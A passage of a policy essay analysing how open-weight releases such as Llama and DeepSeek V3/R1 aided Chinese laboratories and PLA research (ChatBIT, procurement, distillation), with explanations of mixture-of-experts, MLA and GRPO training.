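A laboratory that copies a model's design but not its weights still has to do all the training. 01.AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, used almost exactly Llama's design for Yi-34B, which it released that November. It had renamed two components, and a developer pointed this out on Hugging Face. In February 2024 The New York Times reported that 01.AI had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data".

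EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. All modern language models have very similar designs, and Meta did not invent the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer of 2017. Meta took one of those features, a way of representing word order called rotary embeddings, from work published by researchers at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen.

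01.AI trained its own model, which is the expensive part of the work. *Yi* (2024) describes training on 3.1 trillion tokens, about 50% more than Meta used for Llama 2, and attributes the model's scores, close to GPT-3.5's, to careful work on the data. 01.AI chose 34 billion parameters so that the model could run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The company has an interest in crediting its own engineers, but the model files support its account of having done the training itself. Yi's layers have different dimensions from those of any Llama model, and its token list is twice as long as Llama 2's, so 01.AI could not simply have loaded Meta's weights and continued training.

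Meta could also have revealed the design without releasing any weights, since its research paper described LLaMA in enough detail for a competent team to rebuild it. 01.AI probably benefited from the release mainly through tooling. After the leak, volunteers quickly wrote software for running and fine-tuning LLaMA on ordinary computers, and a new model with the same design could use most of it with little change. This software made Yi easier to adopt but did little to help 01.AI train it.

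### How much time the release saved

The best evidence is how quickly Chinese developers trained comparable models from scratch. Baichuan, founded in Beijing in April 2023, released a 7-billion-parameter model that June, about three and a half months after the LLaMA leak. The company reported that its model scored higher than the LLaMA of the same size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company SenseTime reported that their 104-billion-parameter model had beaten the largest LLaMA. These developers had earlier Chinese work to build on. Tsinghua University had published the weights of a 130-billion-parameter model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, six months before LLaMA appeared.

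Chinese developers overtook Meta's later releases too, sometimes within weeks:

| Meta's model | MMLU score | Chinese open-weight model | MMLU score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 69 | Yi-34B (November 2023) | 76 | 3.5 months |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 80 | Qwen2-72B (June 2024) | 84 | 7 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 85 | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 86 | 8 weeks |

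The developers measured these scores themselves on a public test, so a lead of one point means little. But DeepSeek's first large model also beat Llama 2 70B in November 2023, and its V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B more clearly in December 2024.

The leaked weights therefore saved a laboratory with its own chips and experienced staff at most about three and a half months in 2023. The saving was probably smaller, because such a laboratory could have used GLM-130B or another open model in the meantime. By mid-2024 it was close to zero. A university group with a few graphics cards gained far more, because it could not have trained an equivalent model itself.

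One weakness of this estimate is that engineers who practised on LLaMA in the spring of 2023 may have trained better models that summer as a result. In the catch-up equation, the release may have raised China's speed of learning as well as giving it a one-off lift. Nobody has measured this effect, and it is hard to separate from what the same engineers learned from published papers.

Chinese models have since replaced Llama as the usual starting point for other developers. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen family passed Llama in total Hugging Face downloads in September 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models that others have derived from Qwen.

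### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper in a defence journal describing ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Three of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper drew wide attention that November, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). ChatBIT became the standard example of an American open-weight model helping a rival's armed forces.

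Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public information. Ordinary models invented too many facts for this purpose, so the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue they had collected online. They compared it with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had also built from Llama.

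ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on all four measures the developers used, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. These measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They do not measure accuracy, so an answer that names the wrong missile in the right phrasing can score well. Fine-tuning on military dialogue teaches a model that phrasing. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two examples from the paper. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong, and it gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of combat effectiveness. These examples are weak evidence of the model's reliability because the developers chose them.

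Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that this figure refers to Vicuna. But Vicuna's developers had claimed 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker system than GPT-4, and had used GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna, which ChatBIT beat in June 2024, was a free chatbot from the spring of 2023.

It is also unclear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang, like Cheung, identify it as Llama 2, but they date its release to February 2023, when only the original LLaMA existed. Cheung adds that Meta trained it on one trillion tokens, which is true of the original 13-billion-parameter model but not of Llama 2. In the paper's abstract, the model is called only "LLaMA-13B". ChatBIT was therefore probably built on the model that Meta had tried to limit to approved researchers. If so, the best-known example used to argue against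 publishing weights involved a leak, and withholding Llama 2 would not have prevented ChatBIT.

Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also called the model outdated and said it was already working on Llama 4, according to TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications*. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train large models.

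Pineau's comparison is a good reason to doubt that ChatBIT could do much that Llama could not. But it also shows how much training the researchers avoided by starting from Meta's weights. If each record contained 500 tokens, they trained on 50 million tokens, one twenty-thousandth of what Meta had used.

Other Chinese defence researchers worked with Llama at about the same time. Cheung describes a simulation by researchers at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC in which Llama 2 chose the settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program adjusted them from moment to moment. The reward score, which measured how well the jamming worked, rose by 25 to 31 percent. A research institute under NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated soldiers in training exercises. All of this was research, and Reuters found no statement that ChatBIT had entered service.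 The jamming results came from a simulation, which is far from showing that the system would work against a real radar.

### The turn to Chinese models

By the end of 2024, Chinese military researchers were treating Llama as one option among several. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a December 2024 patent application for a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. Its lead inventor was Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors. The application lists Llama, the international BLOOM model and three Chinese families, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan, as possible starting points. Another NORINCO institute had already chosen ChatGLM for a military intelligence model that October. If designers can substitute one model for another in this way, losing access to any one of them would do little to hinder their work.

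After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the PLA began naming DeepSeek in its requests to suppliers. A Reuters review in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts.

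Dozens of documents is a small number compared with the PLA's AI-related procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) identified more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or roughly 2,250 every six months. If the PLA kept up that pace in 2025, fifty requests for DeepSeek would be about 2 percent of a six-month total. Many AI requests concern cameras, sensors or vehicles and don't call for a language model, so DeepSeek's share of the relevant ones must be higher.

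By 2026 the requests often named several models at once. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises procurement records from a US congressional investigation. In January the PLA asked for servers that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek in a command system. In May it described a project that required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax to run on an internal network without internet access. Open weights let the PLA run these models without sending secrets to the developers.

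Models with Chinese names may still contain American weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. At the time, DeepSeek had only one model of that size, which it had made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from R1. If that is the model the laboratory meant, its "domestic" system was built on weights that Meta had published five months earlier.

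Procurement notices are poor evidence of what the PLA can do. They record what a unit wanted to buy, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. Most of the AI requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Suppliers also have a reason to exaggerate. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not check this claim, which covers the speed of the assessments but not their quality.

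The notices could also understate what the PLA has. Probasco and colleagues saw only unclassified documents, and the PLA would presumably classify its most sensitive projects. The researchers did not count requests by technique or military task because many notices were too vague or covered several at once. The notices are therefore better evidence of the PLA's interests than of how much it has installed. The congressional investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

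### Whether weights were what the army lacked

Michael Horowitz, whose assessment of DeepSeek V4 appears earlier, set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which predicts how a military innovation will spread from how much money it requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have mastered them. An innovation that is cheap but requires major reorganisation can favour newer, more flexible forces over established ones.

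Open weights reduce the money an armed force needs to adopt AI, but not the reorganisation required. Money was never a serious obstacle for the PLA, since training a replacement for ChatBIT's base model would have cost about $270,000 in computing time, plus data and staff. A thousand A100 chips could have done the training in six days. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that free weights help a poor but adaptable armed force more than China's.

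Reorganisation looks harder. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI systems to support decisions partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. But an officer who struggles to assess a battle plan may also struggle to notice when a model has produced a bad one. The PLA's published research also shows uneven understanding of the technology. Cheung and Lau describe experts at an artillery academy who considered R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, so if the account is accurate, these experts misunderstood a basic fact about the models.

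Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli raise a different obstacle in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to copy easily, even with stolen plans. Imperial Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the necessary skills. China found it much harder to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage. Much of the knowledge behind such an aircraft exists only in the experience of the teams that designed and tested it, and a small error in one part can ruin the whole aircraft.

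Gilli and Gilli's argument does not apply to model weights, because a copy is identical to the original. Chinese laboratories also had little trouble training their own models. Researchers had published most of the necessary methods, and William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that Chinese and American AI scientists worked together too closely for China to be shut out. The argument applies better to weapons that use a model. A drone that uses a language model to choose targets also needs good sensors, secure radio links, realistic training data and years of testing, none of which Llama supplied. Chinese researchers complained that Llama lacked military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text.

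The PLA more likely lacked chips. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and seven universities with military ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100, against 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. They argue that export controls on chips slow the PLA both by limiting what it can buy directly and by holding back the Chinese companies whose models it uses. Their documents cannot show how many American chips the PLA has, but they do show that military units kept seeking foreign chips after several free Chinese models became available.

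### Would closed models have kept China out?

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a public letter that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". China is good at espionage, he wrote, and a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive is easy to steal. He expected that if American companies published nothing, large companies and hostile states would still have the best models, while start-ups and universities would go without. A US government review that month also recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them.

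Critics saw the same facts as a failure of control. Cheung called Meta's licence terms "paper tigers" because they banned military use but gave Meta no way to stop the PLA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, warned that international bodies were paying too little attention to the military use of open models.

Cheung is right about the licence, which may even have put the United States at a disadvantage. Until November 2024, Meta's terms barred American military contractors from using Llama, and law-abiding ones presumably complied. Meta lifted the ban for them a few days after the Reuters story (Fortune, 2024), months after the ChatBIT paper appeared. But Cheung goes too far in saying that the adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". His evidence consists of research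 papers, simulations and tests against weak competitors.

It is also doubtful that withholding Llama would have stopped ChatBIT. In July 2023, eleven months before the ChatBIT paper, Baichuan published its own 13-billion-parameter model, which was better at Chinese than LLaMA. The researchers could have used that model instead. This matches Commey's case of a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute.

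Zuckerberg's prediction about theft is harder to test. The LLaMA leak shows that weights shared with many outsiders do not stay secret, but a company protects them much better when it keeps them on its own servers. There is no public evidence that the PLA has used weights stolen from a leading American laboratory, although a successful theft might well stay secret.

China's military has benefited from closed models in another way. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about distillation. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3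 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Not all of the documents show anyone copying an American model. One describes shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which is a routine use of distillation.

These cases partly support Zuckerberg's argument. Rivals can still learn from a closed model, but closing it limits what they get. Unit 96941 considered outside services unsuitable for classified material, so it needed a model it could run on its own network. It could use GPT-3.5 to help train that model but could not install GPT-3.5 there. Closed American models also remain ahead of the best open ones, so closing models seems to protect some lead, even if a short one.

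Zuckerberg's position on open models has shifted with Meta's. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of small open-weight models, and said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Zuckerberg now presents American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and opposes restrictions on foreign ones. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the change fits Mladenovic and colleagues' prediction that developers who are behind have more reason to publish their weights.

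If Muse Spark 1.2 is no better than the Chinese models that anyone can already download, publishing it will give the PLA very little. Publishing a model well ahead of them could give it more. Llama's history is a poor guide to that case, because Chinese developers were never more than about four months from having their own equivalent.

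## DeepSeek V3 and R1: who learned from the release

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory set up in 2023 by the hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng, released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 is a general language model, and R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of both models and unusually detailed accounts of their training, but did not release the training data. Foreign developers could now build on Chinese weights, as Chinese developers had already been able to do with the American Llama models.

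The weights helped anyone who wanted to run a good model cheaply, while the papers mainly helped the much smaller group of people who train large models themselves.

### How V3 saves computing power

A language model is a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. Each layer has an attention block, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers have many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. An ordinary model uses all its weights for every token, but V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

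Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from, plus one that every token uses. A small component called a router scores how well each of the 256 suits the token, picks the eight with the highest scores, weights their outputs in proportion to those scores, and adds them up. If it picked only two experts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the first one's output would get a weight of two thirds and the second's one third.

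Routers tend to send too many tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the chips holding the other experts idle. Developers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router chooses but not how it weights their outputs. After each training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

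V3 also saves memory. As a model writes, it stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token. Later tokens use the key to find the earlier one and the value to get information from it. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are copies of this mechanism working in parallel. With 128 numbers per key and 128 per value, each token would normally take up 32,768 numbers in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values, and adds 64 more to record the token's position. The total of 576 is less than a fiftieth of the original. Llama saves memory more simply, by having several heads share keys and values. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, points out that in DeepSeek's own tests sharing made a model slightly worse, while MLA made it slightly better.

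DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. Other laboratories can skip many of those experiments by copying V3's published design, so the publication mostly saves them costs that DeepSeek's figure excludes.

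### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3. (Some smaller models released with R1 were built on Qwen and Llama, which a table in Luong's *Two Loops* wrongly lists as the basis of R1 itself.) *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, and the training made attempts like its successful ones more likely.

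The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced eleven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

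Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It limits how much one step can change these probabilities, and it penalises the model for moving far from an earlier version of itself. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A laboratory therefore needs many problems that are hard for its model but not impossible.

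An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to predict how well each answer will do, and that model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing power.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. V3's training data probably contained examples of both behaviors. DeepSeek acknowledges that the data included many worked solutions, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

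R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected good answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months before R1's release. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and published little about its training, so outsiders knew such a model was possible but had to guess how to build one.

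### What passed to smaller models

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve six existing Qwen and Llama models. It collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and trained the smaller models to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages. For comparison, they include OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
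|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
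| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter model has about a fiftieth as many weights as R1, yet it reaches 87 percent of R1's AIME score and more than 80 percent of its science and programming scores. The losses grow quickly below that size. The smallest model still does well on MATH-500, but it reaches only a quarter of R1's programming score. It scores 34 percent on GPQA, where guessing would score 25 percent. Small models seem to learn to work step by step more easily than they learn facts or how to write correct programs.

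The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but is well behind GPT-4o in science and programming. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a model of this size outperforms "the best closed-source models", but even in mathematics this is true only because DeepSeek left o1 out of the comparison.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without R1's help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6 percent when it was trained on R1's outputs instead. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics scored 22 percent after reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5 percent. In other trials with small models, the answers grew longer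 and more repetitive without becoming more accurate.

R1's training method worked best on large base models that few organisations could train, so it was most useful to laboratories already close to the frontier. Universities and small companies gained more from R1's answers than from the method.

### The Chinese laboratories that followed

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is the clearest example of a Chinese laboratory reusing V3's design. Raschka describes it as basically the same as V3, with more experts, fewer attention heads and about a trillion weights. Moonshot still trained its own weights, and it used Muon, a newer training algorithm, on a far larger model than anyone had publicly trained with it before. Z.ai borrowed less from V3 for GLM-4.5, which also has three ordinary layers before the first experts and one expert that processes every token, but does not use MLA.

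By July 2026 Moonshot had replaced much of what it took from DeepSeek. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as having 24 layers that still use MLA and 69 that use an attention mechanism Moonshot developed itself. This resembles the switch from copying to innovating in Benhabib and Spiegel's model. Moonshot had overtaken DeepSeek by December 2026, which is the harm that Mladenovic and colleagues' game predicts from turning a weaker competitor into a rival.

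It is harder to say how much Moonshot learned from DeepSeek. Moonshot published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day as the R1 paper, so it had clearly learned to train one independently. DeepSeek had published MLA in May 2024 with an earlier model, V2. Without V3, Moonshot could have scaled up V2's design itself, but at greater risk, because nobody outside DeepSeek would have known whether it worked at that size. V3 probably saved Moonshot some months of experiments, but it did not give Moonshot the ability to build a leading model.

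DeepSeek's success also seems to have persuaded some holdouts in China to publish their models, though most Chinese developers already did. Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi 1.5 private but released those of K2. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but in February 2025 the company announced that it would publish its next Ernie models, and it did so that June. China's turn to open models had begun earlier. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023, and Luong finds that open Chinese models already outnumbered closed ones that year. The number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025.

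### Open models in Chinese factories

Luong argues that two feedback loops strengthen China's position. In the digital loop, laboratories publish models, others improve them, and the improved versions become the starting point for the next round. Moonshot's use of V3 fits this description. In the physical loop, a factory adapts a small open model to its production line. Using the model generates data that improve it, and the factory can then use it for harder tasks. Luong considers the physical loop the more durable advantage because China has so many factories and small models do not need the advanced chips that American export controls restrict.

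If Luong is right, China could lead in industrial AI while its best general models remain months behind. The argument depends on small models being good enough for most factory work. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that they can handle most routine steps in automated tasks at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large models, but the researchers did not measure what factories do. Nvidia sells chips for both large and small models, so it has no obvious reason to favour small ones.

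There is some evidence that Chinese developers adapt open models for physical work. Robotics researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory built a robot-control system from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. Luong's example of a factory in Guangdong is weaker evidence. The plant used AI and data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. The data were useful to the factory, but Luong does not indicate that the system used an open-weight model or that its data helped anyone build a better general model.

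Open weights can make it harder for a laboratory to collect such data. A developer may be able to learn from a factory's requests if the factory uses a closed model through the developer's service, but it receives nothing from a factory that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, unless the factory chooses to share. Luong also describes legal limits on sharing personal data, and quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Chinese government has responded with a national data register and rules that let companies count data as an asset in their accounts.

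A factory in Germany can download the same weights and collect data from its own machines. China's advantage in the physical loop comes from the size of its manufacturing industry and from state support, both of which it had before DeepSeek published anything. Releasing weights increases that advantage only if Chinese factories use them more or better than foreign ones do, and nobody has yet compared the two.

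### What foreign developers took

The clearest European case is Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Raschka found that its language model has the same architecture as V3, except with half as many experts, each twice as large. Mistral did not reuse V3's weights. The model has its own list of tokens, and Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the company trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

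The training method also spread. Mistral used a modified version of GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, and reported that it had not trained on other reasoning models' answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) covers systems trained with GRPO, including SWE-RL, a Meta project that taught a Llama model to fix software bugs and appeared about five weeks after R1.

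Less than three months after R1 appeared, the American company Nvidia had used it to build a model that did better than R1 on science questions. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, published in April 2025, Nvidia took Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, reduced its size, trained it on R1's answers and then applied GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Nvidia reported a score of 76 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, against R1's 71.5.

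DeepSeek's later work has spread too. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that uses a DeepSeek component to select the 2,048 earlier positions most relevant to each new token. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6 percent of the positions, so the model has far less to compute.

Companies can arrive at similar designs without copying each other. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is also a mixture-of-experts model and resembles V3 in outline, but it has fewer, larger experts and does not use MLA. Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts language models years before DeepSeek existed, and Mistral had published the weights of one in 2023. Luong credits R1 with popularising both mixture-of-experts designs and step-by-step reasoning, which are now standard, but o1 had already made step-by-step reasoning the obvious thing to copy.

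R1 also influenced what American companies published. After its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Meta moved away from open releases for a time, and according to Luong, this was partly because it feared that Chinese laboratories had used Llama to speed up their own work.

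### Which side gained more

At the frontier, the release probably helped Chinese laboratories more than the leading American ones. OpenAI already had a reasoning model as good as R1, so it had less to learn from the paper than Moonshot or Z.ai did. American laboratories may have gained from DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and computing power, and they have more chips to use them on. But they do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether they adopted these methods.

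The measurements do not clearly show that the release narrowed the frontier gap. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models also lagged the frontier by four months in early 2026. The lag might have grown without the release, because American companies were spending far more on computing. More visibly, China now has several laboratories near the frontier, and its position no longer depends on any one of them. Mistral, Nvidia and other developers that publish their weights also gained, including some in countries allied with the United States.

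On deployment, the release benefited anyone able to run the models, including many American companies. The full V3 or R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, but the smaller distilled models fit on a single graphics card. The United States remained well ahead in use. Microsoft, cited by Luong, estimated that 28.3 percent of people in the United States and 16.3 percent in China used AI in the second half of 2025, though its data on China were less complete. In August 2025, American services received 93 percent of worldwide visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models. Visit counts exclude people who run downloaded weights, so they understate the use of Chinese models by an unknown amount.

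### Knowledge that stays with people

Mistral Large 3 gives a rough idea of how much a laboratory can learn from a published design. Mistral had V3's architecture, nearly a year to work with it, and 3,000 H200 chips, whereas DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 less capable chips. Yet Raschka judged Mistral Large 3 to be about level with DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025. Mistral may have trained for less time or had other priorities, but the comparison suggests that much of a model's quality comes from things DeepSeek did not publish, such as its choice of training data.

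DeepSeek has shared some of this knowledge. It described two approaches that failed, one that rewarded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible answers as a chess program searches through moves. In September 2025 it published a longer version of the R1 paper with settings that the first version had left out. One is the limit on how much a training step can change the model. If the limit is too low, the model learns less, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. A laboratory without these settings has to find them by trial and error or hire someone who already knows them.

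Zegart and Johnston examined where DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked. They could trace the careers of 201 authors from its first five papers. Of these, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some connection to an American institution, though it lasted only a year for 31 of them. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by Zegart and Johnston, covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was nearly unchanged, at 145 of the 271 whose affiliations were known. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 percent had ended up in China.

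The data come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers that can mix up researchers who share a name. The original study lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and has no known American career. Some of the American connections probably belong to other people, which would mean that an even larger share of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China.

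Zegart and Johnston conclude that America trains researchers who then leave, and that China now produces many who never needed to come to the United States. The second finding matters more for open weights. DeepSeek's staff could make good use of foreign papers and models because Chinese universities and companies had already given these researchers the necessary training. Withholding American weights would not take away that ability.

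American companies can offer such people far more money. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research posts at up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, or roughly $210,000. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These figures are poor guides to typical pay, since one is an advertised salary and the other is a competitor's account of exceptional offers. Even so, the longer R1 paper lists only five of its nearly 200 authors as having left DeepSeek. One of them, Luo Fuli, later led the AI team at the phone maker Xiaomi. In December 2025 Xiaomi released a model that, according to Raschka, matched DeepSeek V3.2 with half as many weights. Luo's move alone cannot explain that result, but hiring a researcher can bring in expertise that a company cannot get by downloading weights.

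The Chinese government appears to share this view of where the valuable knowledge lies. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. If the report is accurate, China was letting its companies give away their weights while restricting travel by the people who made them. The restrictions may keep some know-how in the country, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from colleagues abroad. Most of those who left had been returning anyway, and the rules could discourage the next group from doing so.

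## American companies building on Chinese models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, have all built on Chinese open-weight models, although the best closed models are American. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, spent seven months investigating why. Their committees published the findings in November 2026 as *Beijing's AI Playbook*, in which the chairmen warn that American businesses are coming to depend on developers who answer to Beijing.

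### What the three companies did

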